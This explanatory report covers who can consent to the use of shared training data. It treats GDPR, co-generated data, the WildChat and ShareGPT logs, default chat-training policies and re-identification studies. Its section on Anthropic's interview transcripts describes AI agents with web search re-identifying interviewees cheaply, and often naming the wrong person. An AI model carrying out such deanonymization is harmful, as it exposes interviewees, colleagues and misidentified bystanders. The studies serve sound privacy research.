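# Whose consent counts when many people have a claim on the same training data

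## Who has a claim on a piece of training data

Developers build AI models from training data, which includes web pages, books, code, conversations with chatbots, and people's judgements of a model's answers. A single item, such as one conversation or a rated pair of answers, is called a training record. When a chatbot company offers a choice about training on conversations, it generally offers it only to the account holder. But a conversation often contains other people's words, facts about them, or material that belongs to an employer, and those people and employers may also have rights in it.

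A claimant is anyone with a right or interest in how a developer uses a record. The contributor is the claimant who hands the record over, typically the user who types a prompt. A third party is someone whom the record describes, quotes or makes identifiable, but who did not hand it over. A rights-holder, often an employer, has a legal right over the content, such as copyright or a trade secret.

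### An example record

In an invented case, an employee of a medical supplies firm uses a chatbot on a personal plan. A customer has complained that the firm's website dropped her repeat order, giving her name and mentioning her diabetes. A colleague has emailed the employee to blame another team's careless change. The employee pastes the email, the complaint and twelve lines of the ordering code into the chatbot and asks for a fix and a polite reply. The model gives two answers. Some weeks later, a paid annotator who works for a contractor of the AI company reads the exchange and ranks the second answer above the first.

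The AI company now holds one record containing two kinds of data. The pasted text and the answers are interaction data, which is whatever passes through an AI tool in use. The ranking is preference data, which developers use to train models to behave as people want. The employee, the colleague, the customer, the employer, the annotator and the AI company all have some claim on the record. If a programmer at the firm copied some of the twelve lines from an open-source project, the author of that project has a claim too.

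### What each claimant can do

Of the people whose words or facts went into the prompt, only the employee has an agreement with the AI company, in the form of its terms of service. Under those terms, the employee's control is mostly limited to whatever setting the company offers. Owning the text doesn't necessarily add to that control. *From co-generated data to generative AI* (Massey, Simperl and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's 2023 terms, under which users owned what they typed and OpenAI assigned them its rights in the answers, but OpenAI could still train on both.

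The colleague and the customer have no contract with the AI company. Their main claim comes from data protection law, which covers information about identifiable people, whoever holds it. Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, the AI company is a controller, meaning an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. It must explain to both of them what it does with their data and let them see it, contest it and sometimes have it deleted. The strength of their claim depends on the company's legal ground for using the data. If the company relies on consent, it can't use their data without it. If it relies on its own legitimate interests, which doesn't require consent, they can object, but the company may carry on if it shows compelling reasons that override theirs.

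The employer's claim differs because it concerns the content. Copyright in the code usually belongs to the firm, and a developer who copies the code needs either a licence or a legal exception, which varies considerably by country. Massey and colleagues (2024) found that EU law lets developers mine text and data unless the rights-holder has expressly reserved its rights, while Japan allows training on copyrighted works, even commercially, unless this would unreasonably harm the owner. The British exception covered only non-commercial research, and in the United States the answer depended on "fair use", which the courts were still working out. The European reservation is of little help in the example, because a firm that never published its code has had no obvious place to post one.

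The firm can also invoke confidentiality. The employment contract binds the employee to it, so the firm could discipline or sue the employee for pasting the code. The firm's claim against the AI company is weaker, because it generally applies only once the company knows, or ought to know, that it received the code through a breach of confidence.

The type of account matters as much as the content here. According to Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training*, the company, which makes the Claude chatbot, does not train on chats from its business products unless the customer joins a partner programme or someone opts in or sends feedback, such as a thumbs-up. If the employee had pasted the same text into a business account, Anthropic would not have trained on it by default. On a personal plan, nobody asks the employer whether the text can be used for training.

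The annotator's claim is chiefly about labour. Massey and colleagues studied Karya, an Indian company that pays rural workers to label data, and thought copyright was unlikely to cover a single worker's labels, since a label is not an original work. Karya owns the copyright in the assembled database. It voluntarily pays at least five dollars an hour and promises royalties on resale, but Massey and colleagues warn that it is not typical of the industry. An annotator normally gets a wage and has no say over what their labels are used to train.

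| Kind of claim | Who has it in the example | What it gives them |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Customer, colleague, employee, annotator | Notice, access, objection and requests for deletion; a veto only where the developer relies on consent |
| Copyright or licence | Employer; any open-source author; perhaps the customer, for the text of her complaint | A veto, unless an exception covers training |
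| Confidentiality and contract | Employer | Action against the employee; a veto over the AI company's use only in some circumstances |
| Terms of service | Employee and AI company | For the employee, a setting; for the company, permission to use what the employee submits |
| Labour | Annotator | Pay and working conditions |

Copyright and confidentiality therefore come closest to a power to block use. But that power is of little use to a claimant who does not know about the record. The firm does not know about the paste, and the customer cannot find out which AI company holds her complaint.

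### Co-generated data

Lawyers call data "co-generated" when someone other than its holder helped to generate it. The term comes from *Principles for a Data Economy* (2023), a set of model rules that the American Law Institute and the European Law Institute adopted in 2021. The rules are not law, but their approach influenced the EU's Data Act (European Law Institute, *Guide to the ALI ELI Principles for a Data Economy*, 2023).

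Principle 18 ranks the ways of contributing to data. Being the subject of the information, or owning the thing it is about, comes first. Producing the data through one's own activity comes second, assembling it into something of a new quality third, and supplying the software that generated it last. In the example, the customer and the colleague have the best claim to count as contributors, even though the AI company has had no dealings with them. The employee and the annotator come next, and the company comes last insofar as it only supplied the software.

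Ranking high among the claimants does not give someone a veto. The European Law Institute lists four possible rights in co-generated data, which are to access it, to make the holder stop using it, to have errors corrected, and to share in profits. The right to stop use normally applies only if the use causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, and its purpose conflicts with the way the person came to contribute. The customer easily meets the second condition, since she wrote to get her supplies and might never have mentioned her diabetes had she known where the letter would go. She may well fail the first, because although a model repeating her name and illness to a stranger would surely count as harm, the presence of her letter among billions of words probably would not.

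A share of profits is even rarer. The claimant's contribution must have been irreplaceable or have required significant effort or expense, the holder's profits must be exceptionally high, and the claimant must have been in no position to bargain. The annotator could perhaps show the last two but would struggle to show the first, because another worker could have supplied the same ranking in a few minutes.

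### Consent and its substitutes

In ordinary ethics, a person who consents releases someone else from a duty. A patient who agrees to an operation, for example, releases the surgeon from the duty not to cut. Consent works only if the person understands roughly what will happen, could have refused, and means to agree. People can release others only from duties owed to themselves, which matters a great deal for shared records. If a record concerns both an employee and a customer, the employee can give up some of their own privacy but not the customer's, just as a patient cannot consent to surgery on someone else.

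European law builds on the same idea and makes it stricter. Article 4(11) of the GDPR, which barnoldlaw (2020), a law blog, reproduces, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", the data subject being the person whom the data concerns. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains each condition in a short guide, and a consent that fails one of them is invalid:

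- Freely given: the person has a real choice and can refuse or withdraw without suffering for it. The EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026) names the relation between employer and employee as an imbalance of power that can spoil consent, so the colleague's yes would be doubtful if the firm were the one asking.
- Specific: people can accept one purpose and refuse another. "Improving user experience" is too vague to count.
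- Informed: the person knows who is asking, for what purpose, what type of data it concerns, and that they can withdraw.
- Unambiguous: the person does something to agree. Silence, inactivity and boxes ticked in advance do not count.

The EDPB adds that organisations often need explicit consent for sensitive data, such as the customer's diabetes. Explicit consent means an express statement, such as a signed form.

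*I Clicked “I Agree”, But What Am I Really Consenting To?* (2025), an essay on the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, argues that nobody can foresee the uses of a general model, so no consent to them can be specific or informed. This seems right about blanket consent to whatever a model may later do, but less convincing about consent to training itself, since most people can understand and refuse a purpose like "train our next chat model on this conversation".

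In practice, users often encounter licences and notices rather than requests for consent. A licence is a rights-holder's permission to use content, and it does not remove the rights of the people the content describes. If the firm licensed its complaints file to an AI company, the customer would still have her data protection rights. A notice only provides information. Anthropic's *Model training notice*, for example, explains how the company may incidentally process the personal data of people who have never registered for its services.

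A company with an opt-in policy uses data only if the person agrees, while one with an opt-out policy uses it unless the person objects. Anthropic switched Claude.ai from opt-in to opt-out in September 2025 (Wheeler 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Wheeler calls this an opt-out consent model, which is common usage but doesn't fit the European definition of consent, under which silence is never agreement. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) therefore treats an unconditional opt-out as a safeguard that can help a developer justify using data without consent.

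The legal ground for such use is usually legitimate interests, which applies only if harm to the people affected doesn't outweigh the developer's interest. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, EU governments agreed on 21 October 2026 to seek a change to the GDPR that would explicitly let developers rely on this ground to process personal data for building and running AI. That would confirm what many companies already do on a disputed legal basis. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the governments would also let developers train on sensitive data, which could include the customer's diabetes, under new safeguards. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

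US recording law has two rules about whose consent is needed, and they can also be applied to shared records. Under a one-party rule, the consent of one participant in a conversation is enough, so the employee's consent would let the developer use the whole record. Under an all-party rule, every participant must consent, so the developer would also need consent from the colleague and the customer.

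### Why withdrawal does not reach a trained model

A model is a very large set of numbers called weights. In general training, a program feeds an enormous quantity of text through the model, repeatedly measuring how badly the model predicts each next piece and shifting all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Preference training comes afterwards and uses rankings like the annotator's to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. The example record could be used at either stage, with the pasted text as something to predict and the ranking as something to imitate.

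Once the customer's complaint has shifted the weights, nobody can simply subtract its influence, because every later shift started from weights that the complaint had already moved. Removing it exactly means going back to a copy of the model from before the complaint came in and training again without it. For a large model, that means repeating much of an expensive run. Researchers are working on cheaper "unlearning" methods that try to suppress what a model absorbed from particular data, but these only approximate the result of retraining.

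Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting* explains that switching training off keeps a user's new and stored chats out of future training runs, but the data stays in models already trained and in runs already under way. European law does not demand much more of a company that had valid consent. Withdrawing consent ends permission only for the future, according to Thomas Helbing's *Consent (Article 4(11) GDPR)*, although the person can generally then have the stored data erased if no other legal ground supports keeping it.

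It is harder to decide whether running the finished model still uses the person's data. Anthropic says that models do not store text as a database does, and that it does not link personal data in its training set to particular individuals, which limits its ability to answer requests about them. Even if both points are true, the customer may still be exposed, because a model with no entry to delete can sometimes reproduce a passage from its training data. The EDPB therefore does not treat every model as anonymous. It considers a model anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it, by deliberate extraction or ordinary queries, is insignificant.

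If a developer used the data unlawfully in the first place, regulators can go further than any withdrawal of consent. They can order the developer to erase the part of the dataset it used unlawfully or, where this is impossible, the whole dataset or the model itself. The order must be proportionate, and regulators may weigh the gravity of the breach, the volume of personal data and the cost of the remedy. One customer's complaint would be very unlikely to justify deleting a model.

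## Published chat logs and the people mentioned in them

An AI company that keeps a conversation private can still delete it before the next training run. Once the conversation is published, deleting it is not enough, because other people may already have downloaded it and trained models on it. Researchers still publish conversations, and they have good reason to. Chatbot companies hold most real conversations and rarely release them, so outsiders have little data for studying how people use chatbots or for building their own.

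### WildChat

In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe offering the public free access, without an account, to two chatbots, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. In return, users let the researchers collect and publish their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they collected just over a million conversations in 68 languages from about 205,000 IP addresses.

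Visitors consented in two steps. They first had to accept terms that allowed their prompts, the chatbot's answers and technical details about their device to be collected, published, stored for as long as necessary, and used for research, service improvement and product development. A pop-up then required them to confirm one point, that "my data may be published or shared". Anyone who declined could not reach the chatbot, so they left no record.

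This is fairly good consent. The researchers asked before collecting anything, they asked about publication separately, and visitors who refused lost only access to a free service. The EDPB might still find a purpose like "service improvement" too vague. Users who later changed their minds would also have had trouble withdrawing consent, because without accounts the researchers could not easily tell which conversations were theirs.

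But visitors could agree only for "my data". If someone pasted in a colleague's email, the colleague had seen neither screen, and Zhao and colleagues could not know who the colleague was. They tried to remove such people's details from the conversations with Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that searches text for personal details, and added their own rules to catch names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web links in English, Chinese, Russian and several other languages. Lawyers at the Allen Institute for AI, the US research institute that hosts the dataset, review each release.

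The published files still give the time of each conversation, the user's country and state, the browser version and the languages the browser accepts. They also include a hash of the internet address, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same address. Zhao and colleagues write that nobody could feasibly trace a conversation back to an individual, but concede that researchers could link conversations from the same user. Linking them may identify a person who mentions their job in one conversation and their town in another.

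Zhao and colleagues intended WildChat for training as well as study. They further trained a small open model on the raw conversations, and it scored slightly higher on a standard test than two other open chatbots of the same size. Other researchers have since extracted preference data from the dataset. So an email that a user pasted from a colleague could end up shaping models that neither of them has heard of.

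### ShareGPT

ShareGPT was a Chrome extension for sharing ChatGPT conversations. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *“It's a Fair Game”, or Is It?*, studied a collection of 50,496 chat histories that its users shared between December 2022 and March 2023. The users had chosen to share, but Zhang and colleagues think they may not have expected their chats to appear on a public website. The collection nevertheless became a popular source of training data among academics and open-source developers. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, criticize it for lacking user consent.

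ShareGPT differs from WildChat mainly in what a user could achieve by refusing. A WildChat visitor could object to publication when it mattered. A ShareGPT user could keep a conversation out of the training data only by not sharing it, and someone sharing a funny exchange with a friend had no particular reason to think about training. Third parties were no better off in either collection.

Zhang and colleagues also faced an awkward choice about whether to read conversations without the writers' permission. They compared themselves to security researchers who study leaked passwords, and argued that their work could help prevent further leaks. They quoted nothing word for word and left out all personal details. These precautions limit the harm, but the researchers still substituted their own judgement for the users' consent.

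### What the logs contained about other people

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues used the software Presidio to find ShareGPT conversations with personal details. They deliberately took more from the group with the most, and read 200 conversations by hand, about 10,400 messages in all. Of the 200 conversations, 106 contained personal details. Because the researchers went looking for such details, the count doesn't show how common they were in ShareGPT as a whole. Presidio had flagged all 200 conversations, but in nearly half of them it had found only such things as facts about celebrities or made-up phone numbers.

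Zhang and colleagues found that users commonly disclosed other people's information when a task involved friends, colleagues or clients. One user wanted advice on a complaint about living conditions and pasted the whole email exchange, including the name, email address and phone number of the staff member handling it. A lawyer supplied client information to get help with an opening statement. Another user asked for a story about a named friend and mentioned the friend's sexuality. Some care was also evident, as when a user replaced every name with a placeholder before asking for help with messages from patients.

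In 2024, Mireshghallah and colleagues took a larger, more random sample of 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, with no more than one per internet address so that heavy users would not dominate. A commercial Microsoft detector found personal details in over 70% of them, even though WildChat's makers had already cleaned the text. GPT-4 labeled almost 15% of the conversations as touching on sensitive topics, such as sexual preferences or drug use, that a search for names and numbers would not catch.

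The 70% figure includes names of organisations as well as people, and a large part of WildChat consists of requests for fiction, where it is hard to tell whether a character has a real person's name. The share of conversations that expose a real, identifiable person must therefore be lower, perhaps much lower. Still, when Mireshghallah and colleagues checked the rarer categories, such as email and street addresses, almost all the labels were correct, including one for a passport number, and many of the details belonged to real people.

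Some of the examples clearly concern third parties. One user wanted help with a business email reporting that a named person had agreed to a lower figure in a negotiation. Another, a lecturer, was writing a reference that gave a student's mark. A third pasted a code file whose header contained a programmer's full name and work email address. The detector also found personal details in 48% of translation requests, which are likely to include other people's words, since people often need a translation of something they didn't write.

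Mireshghallah and colleagues had planned to count quoted emails and messages, the category that would best measure the problem, but they dropped it because GPT-4 was right about such text less than 70% of the time in a hand check. It remains unclear how often WildChat users pasted in other people's correspondence. Before publishing, the researchers notified WildChat's maintainers of the sensitive examples they had found.

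### Anthropic's interview transcripts

WildChat's users accepted publication in order to use a chatbot, whereas participants in Anthropic's Interviewer dataset of December 2025 signed up for interviews that would be published. The company had its Claude model interview 1,250 working people about how they use AI, for ten to fifteen minutes each, and put the transcripts online. Anthropic (2025) recruited 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs through crowdwork platforms. According to the company, all of them gave informed consent to both the research and the public release of the transcripts. It also redacted some details before publishing.

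In the general workforce group, 69% mentioned a social stigma attached to using AI at work. One fact-checker described keeping quiet when a colleague said they hated AI, and added, "I don't tell anyone my process." Identifying the fact-checker would reveal their AI use to the colleagues they were hiding it from.

Researchers soon began testing whether they could work out who the interviewees were. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used widely available AI models with web search to compare scientists' descriptions of their work with published research. Each attempt cost less than fifty cents and took about four minutes. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 transcripts in May, and *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) repeated it in October with a stricter test.

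| Study | Transcripts examined | Matches | What counted as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, January 2026 | 24 scientists' interviews that mentioned a publication | 6 (25%) | The publication itself, which Li checked by hand against the interview |
| Li and colleagues, May 2026 | All 1,250 | 53 (4.2%) | A specific person or a small group, such as a paper's authors |
| Wen and Li, October 2026 | All 1,250 | 43 (3.4%) | The same named person in repeated searches |

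The 25% is a share of the scientists who had talked about published work, and equals about 5% of all 125 scientists. A match didn't always identify one person. Some of the publications were theses, which have a single author, but a paper with several authors leaves a shortlist. Wen and Li also cite a February 2026 study by Simon Lermen and colleagues that identified 9 of 33 scientists in the same dataset.

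The October study shows how easily the risk can be overstated. In the first pass, the model gave a high-confidence candidate for 124 transcripts, or 9.9%. Sixty of those candidates were the published Anthropic dataset itself, which the model had found online, and three were businesses. The other 61 were named individuals. Wen and Li then ran further searches to remove unstable answers, which left 43.

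Scientists were easier to identify than other participants, as expected, since their papers, university pages and dissertations are public. Only three of the 43 were creatives. Searches for people in the general workforce mostly led to professional and business websites.

### How sure the matches are

No participant has confirmed a match, so the evidence is indirect. Li and colleagues compared transcripts with candidates by hand, with help from experts. Wen and Li relied on repetition, which rules out random answers but not systematic mistakes, since a model may pick the same wrong person every time.

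To measure accuracy on cases with known answers, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on the public web pages of real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. The five best model set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. When the six strongest set-ups reported high confidence, 89% to 97% of the people they named were correct. This is some reason to trust confident matches in the real dataset too.

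The 47% figure does not apply to the 1,250 interviewees, though. The people behind the artificial interviews had all described themselves publicly, which most crowdworkers have not, and Wen and Li warn against treating their results as an estimate for the population. AI tools available in 2026 could probably identify about 40 to 50 of the interviewees, with possible errors in both directions, and scientists are at higher risk.

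That number can also grow. One scientist in Li's study described a project that seemed to be still under review, and Li found earlier papers by what looked like much the same team. Once the paper comes out, a search may well identify the scientist. A dataset that was reasonably safe when published may become less safe as the public record grows and models improve.

### Why removing names is not enough

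Tools like Presidio look for predefined types of information, such as names, email addresses and dates. But interviewees are often identifiable from a combination of ordinary facts, such as a job, an unusual project and the years it took. Zhang and colleagues had already noticed this in ShareGPT. A user who appeared to be an elementary school teacher asked for a teaching plan and mentioned the grade, the school and its district. Those details and the lesson topic might be enough to identify the teacher, even though the teacher's name never appears.

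Li and colleagues ran Presidio over the 53 real interviews in which they had identified someone, then tried to identify the interviewees again with three AI models. Depending on the model, between 26 and 40 were still identifiable. Wen and Li masked the names in 143 of their artificial interviews where at least one model had already identified the person. This cut the average success rate only from 75% to 62%, and at least one model still identified the right person in 85% of the interviews.

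These results cast doubt on the usual way of cleaning chat logs. WildChat's makers used Presidio plus their own rules, and Wen and Li list several other collections that use the same general approach, including SWE-chat, a 2026 set of conversations with coding tools. WildChat's users may be less exposed than Anthropic's interviewees, since a request to fix a spreadsheet contains less biography than an interview about someone's career. But WildChat is about 800 times larger, so if only one in a thousand of its conversations could be traced, that would still be about a thousand conversations. Li also cites 2024 research that matched ChatGPT logs to published articles containing machine-written text.

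Stronger methods exist, but they make the transcripts less useful. Li and colleagues built a system that finds the passages most useful to a searcher and rewrites them in more general terms. It left seven or fewer of the 53 interviewees identifiable, but kept only around 70% to 76% of the information the researchers wanted to preserve, compared with 96% for Presidio. At their strictest setting, methods with a formal mathematical guarantee of privacy prevented every match but left none of that information recoverable. Wen and Li replaced true details with plausible false ones, which roughly halved the rate of successful identification. However, anyone studying such transcripts would be studying invented facts, and some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

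Another approach is to tell the models not to identify people. In Wen and Li's tests, this worked better on average than any change to the text, but the models often still found the person's name during the search and only left it out of the answer. It also does little to stop someone running a downloaded model, who can omit the instruction.

### Whether consent covered re-identification

The day after the dataset appeared, Li wrote to Anthropic and suggested that it take the dataset down, at least temporarily, explain the risk to the participants, and ask for their consent again. By Li's account, the company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then changed the dataset's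 description to make clear that the consent covered raw transcripts, and had done nothing further by 8 January 2026.

A spokesperson made a similar point in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*, adding that the company had not attributed any response to an individual and that it follows rigorous protocols in research where people expect anonymity. Wen and Li say they also notified Anthropic of their results.

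Anthropic's defence is partly persuasive. If people agreed to publish their words verbatim, a version with some details removed exposes them less than they accepted. Anyone who publishes something also takes the risk that a reader will recognise them. On this view, re-identification is a consequence of publication, and the company did not need to ask about it separately.

However, much depends on what the participants thought they were accepting. Anthropic has not published the full consent process, but Li found that the interviewer told people in the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". This was true of what Anthropic itself would do, but most people would probably take it to mean that nobody would find out who they were. Anyone who believed that had not accepted the risk of being identified.

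The advice to leave out identifying details was also hard to follow. Participants had to know which details could identify them, and the research on removing names suggests that even specialised software can't reliably detect these. The interview questions made it harder. Claude asked the scientists to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final output, which they could hardly have done while following the advice. In several cases, its follow-up questions drew out the remaining details that made the project recognisable.

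A surgeon has to warn a patient of any serious risk that only the surgeon knows about. Anthropic builds the kind of model that can search the web and compare documents, and Li had initial results within a day of the release using tools available to anyone. The company was in a better position than its participants to foresee results like Li's.

The consent probably covers publication, and perhaps recognition by a colleague who reads the transcript. It probably doesn't cover systematic identification by strangers, particularly for people who heard the reassurance about attribution. Anthropic could have found out by asking participants again, as Li proposed. Removing the dataset would not have recalled the copies already downloaded, but it would have given participants who objected some protection against new downloads.

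The terms have changed for interviews completed since 23 March 2026. Anthropic says it may publish de-identified responses, or share responses with selected outsiders such as researchers and journalists, according to choices the participant makes during the session. This is better than asking for blanket consent, but "de-identified" is a weaker assurance than it sounds unless the company does considerably more than remove names.

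Anthropic has also tried an alternative to publishing conversations. In spring 2026, three outside research institutions ran their own studies of Claude use through Anthropic Insights, the tool Anthropic's staff use to analyse patterns across millions of conversations, and the company carried out a further privacy audit of what it shared. This avoids putting transcripts online for anyone to search, but it makes researchers depend on the company for access, a problem that public datasets like WildChat were supposed to solve.

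### Colleagues, employers and people misidentified

Even if every participant had fully understood the risk, they could have accepted it only for themselves. Li reports that some interviewees implicitly criticised colleagues or collaborators for their research practices or their use of AI. Identifying an interviewee would make those people much easier to identify. If a searcher matches a transcript to a scientific paper, the criticised collaborator may well be a listed co-author. The collaborator had no say in the interview and no way to make the interviewee harder to find.

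A third party may sometimes be recognisable without any searching. A creative director told Claude that, because of AI, they had stopped hiring a product photographer who used to charge $2,000 a day, and Anthropic quoted the remark in its announcement. Strangers could not identify the photographer from that remark, but the photographer might recognise the story, and so might people who know them both.

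Employers are exposed in a similar way, because a person's workplace is usually easy to look up once their name is known. Li notes that some of the uses of AI that participants described may break rules, such as a researcher giving data to an outside AI tool against their institution's policy. Li treats this as speculative, since the transcripts rarely contain enough detail to establish a violation. An institution and its employee would still face questions if they were linked to such a transcript, even if the text didn't name the employer or include confidential material.

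Searches can also harm people with no connection to the dataset. In Wen and Li's tests, models sometimes had the right name in their search results but did not choose it, and in 82% of those cases they named a specific wrong person. A colleague or employer could attribute opinions about AI, or complaints about workmates, to someone who never gave an interview. Wen and Li withheld the names behind their 43 matches partly for this reason, but someone searching out of curiosity or resentment may not be as careful.

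## Chatbot companies that train on users' conversations by default

Unlike Anthropic's interviewees, who had signed up for a study, most people who talk to a chatbot have signed up only to use it. Whether the company trains on what they type usually depends on one account setting. Anthropic changed how that setting works in autumn 2025, and the change is easy to trace because the company keeps its old terms online.

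### What Anthropic changed

Under the February version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025), the company did not train on a user's prompts or Claude's answers unless the user had opted in or another exception applied. In late August it announced new terms for its Free, Pro and Max personal plans. According to *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), these terms cover ordinary chats and sessions in Claude Code, its programming tool, from personal accounts. They do not apply to business, government and education customers, or to companies that build Claude into their own software.

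Existing users saw a pop-up window and had until 28 September to decide, a deadline Anthropic later extended to 8 October. After that, nobody could keep using Claude without choosing. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025), accepting the new policy let Anthropic use all new chats, and old ones only if the user resumed them. A 2024 conversation containing a colleague's email could therefore become training data if the user returned to it with another question.

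Anthropic describes this arrangement in three ways. In the announcement, users have a choice "to allow" training. In the privacy policy, the company may train "unless you opt out through your account settings". In its separate policy for non-users, it uses chats where the user "has opted into" training. The second description is the most accurate, because accepting the terms meant agreeing to training unless the user changed the setting. Existing users did have to answer, which is better than a change they could have missed.

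Anthropic also extended how long it keeps conversations, from 30 days to five years for users who allow training. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* now describes the stored copies as de-identified. If a user deletes a chat, Anthropic excludes it from future training and removes it from its storage systems within 30 days. The longer period lets the company use a chat that mentions other people in any training run over five years.

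These terms still apply. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, found the opt-out in both the January and July 2026 versions of the privacy policy. The latest version, dated 10 September 2026 and captured by ConductAtlas on 21 October, mainly changed the section for South Korea.

### Conversations that Anthropic can use after an opt-out

Anthropic may still use a conversation after the user has turned training off if its automated systems flag the chat for a safety review or the user sends it in as feedback. Both exceptions existed before the company switched to opt-out.

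The first exception, for flagged conversations, has a good justification. Without it, people who want Claude's help with a crime could turn training off, and Anthropic would lose the examples it most needs for detecting them. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* mentions using these conversations to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its usage rules. The privacy policy also permits using them to advance "AI safety research". The exception probably also burdens bystanders, since a conversation about an overdose or a stalker is more likely than most to be flagged and often concerns someone other than the user.

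The second exception is harder to defend in its present form. When a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation, removes the link to the user's account, and may train on it. Suppose the employee in the invented example had turned training off, then clicked thumbs-down because the draft reply to the customer was clumsy. Anthropic would receive the customer's name and the fact that the customer has diabetes along with the rating. The employee did do something to agree, but most people who rate an answer probably think they are sending only that answer.

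| Conversation | Can Anthropic train on it? | How long Anthropic may keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal account, training allowed | Yes | Up to five years, de-identified |
| Personal account, training off | No, unless flagged or rated | 30 days |
| Flagged for safety review | Yes, for safety purposes | Up to two years; safety scores up to seven |
| Rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Yes, the whole conversation | Five years |
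| Business account | Not by default | Usually 30 days on the developer platform |

Users have one more option. Anthropic does not train on "incognito" chats, even when the account allows training.

### What people named in a chat can do

Anthropic's notice for people who are not its users dates from December 2024. At first it covered personal data from the web and licensed datasets. The company renamed it the Non-User Privacy Policy in September 2025, and the current version also lists users' conversations as a source. The policy therefore applies to the customer in the example, although she has no particular reason to look for it.

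In its *Notice On Model Training* (2024), Anthropic relies on legitimate interests as its legal ground, as Meta does to train on public posts in Europe. Anthropic argues that training makes its services more accurate and that the models benefit the public through medical research, education and software. Because the company doesn't rely on consent, the customer can only object, where the law lets her, and Anthropic may continue if it shows compelling grounds. Her right is weaker than the EDPB's unconditional opt-out and the employee's ability to turn training off without giving a reason.

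The right is also hard to use. Even if the customer learns where her complaint went, Anthropic may ask her to prove her identity, and anyone acting for her needs evidence that they are authorized to do so. In Europe and the UK, the company has a month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex.

Anthropic may also be unable to find the record, because it automatically separates chats from users' accounts before using them and filters or obscures sensitive details. These steps protect people, but if the filter catches the customer's name and misses her diabetes and the details of her order, a search for her name will find nothing while the rest of her letter stays in the data. Her best chance may be to ask the employee to delete the chat, which requires no proof of identity and no balancing of interests.

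Anthropic puts much of the responsibility for third parties on users. It encourages them not to process personal data with its products, which is hard to reconcile with people using a chatbot to help with their correspondence. Since July 2026, its privacy policy has also made users responsible for having the rights and permissions needed for whatever they submit. That might help Anthropic in a dispute with a user, but it does little for a customer whose details an employee submits, because nobody checks whether the employee asked her.

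Whether Anthropic trains on a text also depends on how it reached Claude. Anthropic's help page excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, but includes anything a user copies into the chat and data collected through Claude for Chrome, its browser extension. So the exclusion covers the raw text of a colleague's document if Claude fetches it from a shared folder, but not if the user pastes it. This exclusion appears to rest only on the help page, since under the privacy policy whatever Claude retrieves from a connected service becomes part of the user's inputs.

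### Six developers compared

Anthropic's switch brought it into line with its competitors. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, compared the privacy terms of six US developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. By some estimates, the six account for nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The researchers started from each company's main policy, followed its links, and opened an account with each chatbot to see what new users were shown. They analysed the resulting 28 documents by hand, mainly against California's privacy law. They used the policies of May 2025 but also took account of Anthropic's later change.

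Their main results were:

| Practice | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats by default | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offers a way to opt out | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps chats indefinitely | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Personalises the chatbot | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
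| Allows accounts for ages 13 to 18 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

King and colleagues conclude that all six companies appear to train on chats by default, but the evidence for Amazon is weaker than for the others. Neither of the two Amazon policies they read mentions AI training. They relied on a notice in the interface of Nova, Amazon's chatbot, that the company may review and keep conversations to "provide, develop, and improve our services, including AI models". The notice makes training likely but does not specify whether Amazon trains on every user's chats by default.

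The table also lists Google as offering an opt-out, but the text of the study groups Google with Meta as companies without a clear way to opt out. The "no" entries for keeping chats indefinitely apply only to ordinary conversations, because all six companies appear to keep some chats without limit, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. The study shows what companies allow themselves to do. Several policies say only that the company "may" train on chats, and King and colleagues take this to mean that the company does so unless it rules out the practice.

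The most important finding for third parties is that only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details from chats before training. It also excluded the contents of uploaded files. Google and OpenAI asked users not to enter anything they would not want a human reviewer to see. That advice is reasonable for a user's own secrets, but a customer cannot follow it when someone else pastes their complaint into a chat.

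King and colleagues recommend that lawmakers require opt-in for training, because most people never change a default. They especially object to OpenAI's label for its setting, "Improve the model for everyone", which they think makes refusal feel selfish. Developers reply that real conversations make models better for everyone, and Microsoft adds that diverse conversations help its models serve different regions and languages. Opt-in would respect users' wishes more reliably, and because fewer users would agree, it would also keep many third parties' details out of training. But companies would still ask only the user. King and colleagues also recommend that companies filter personal information from chats by default, which would protect third parties whatever the user chose.

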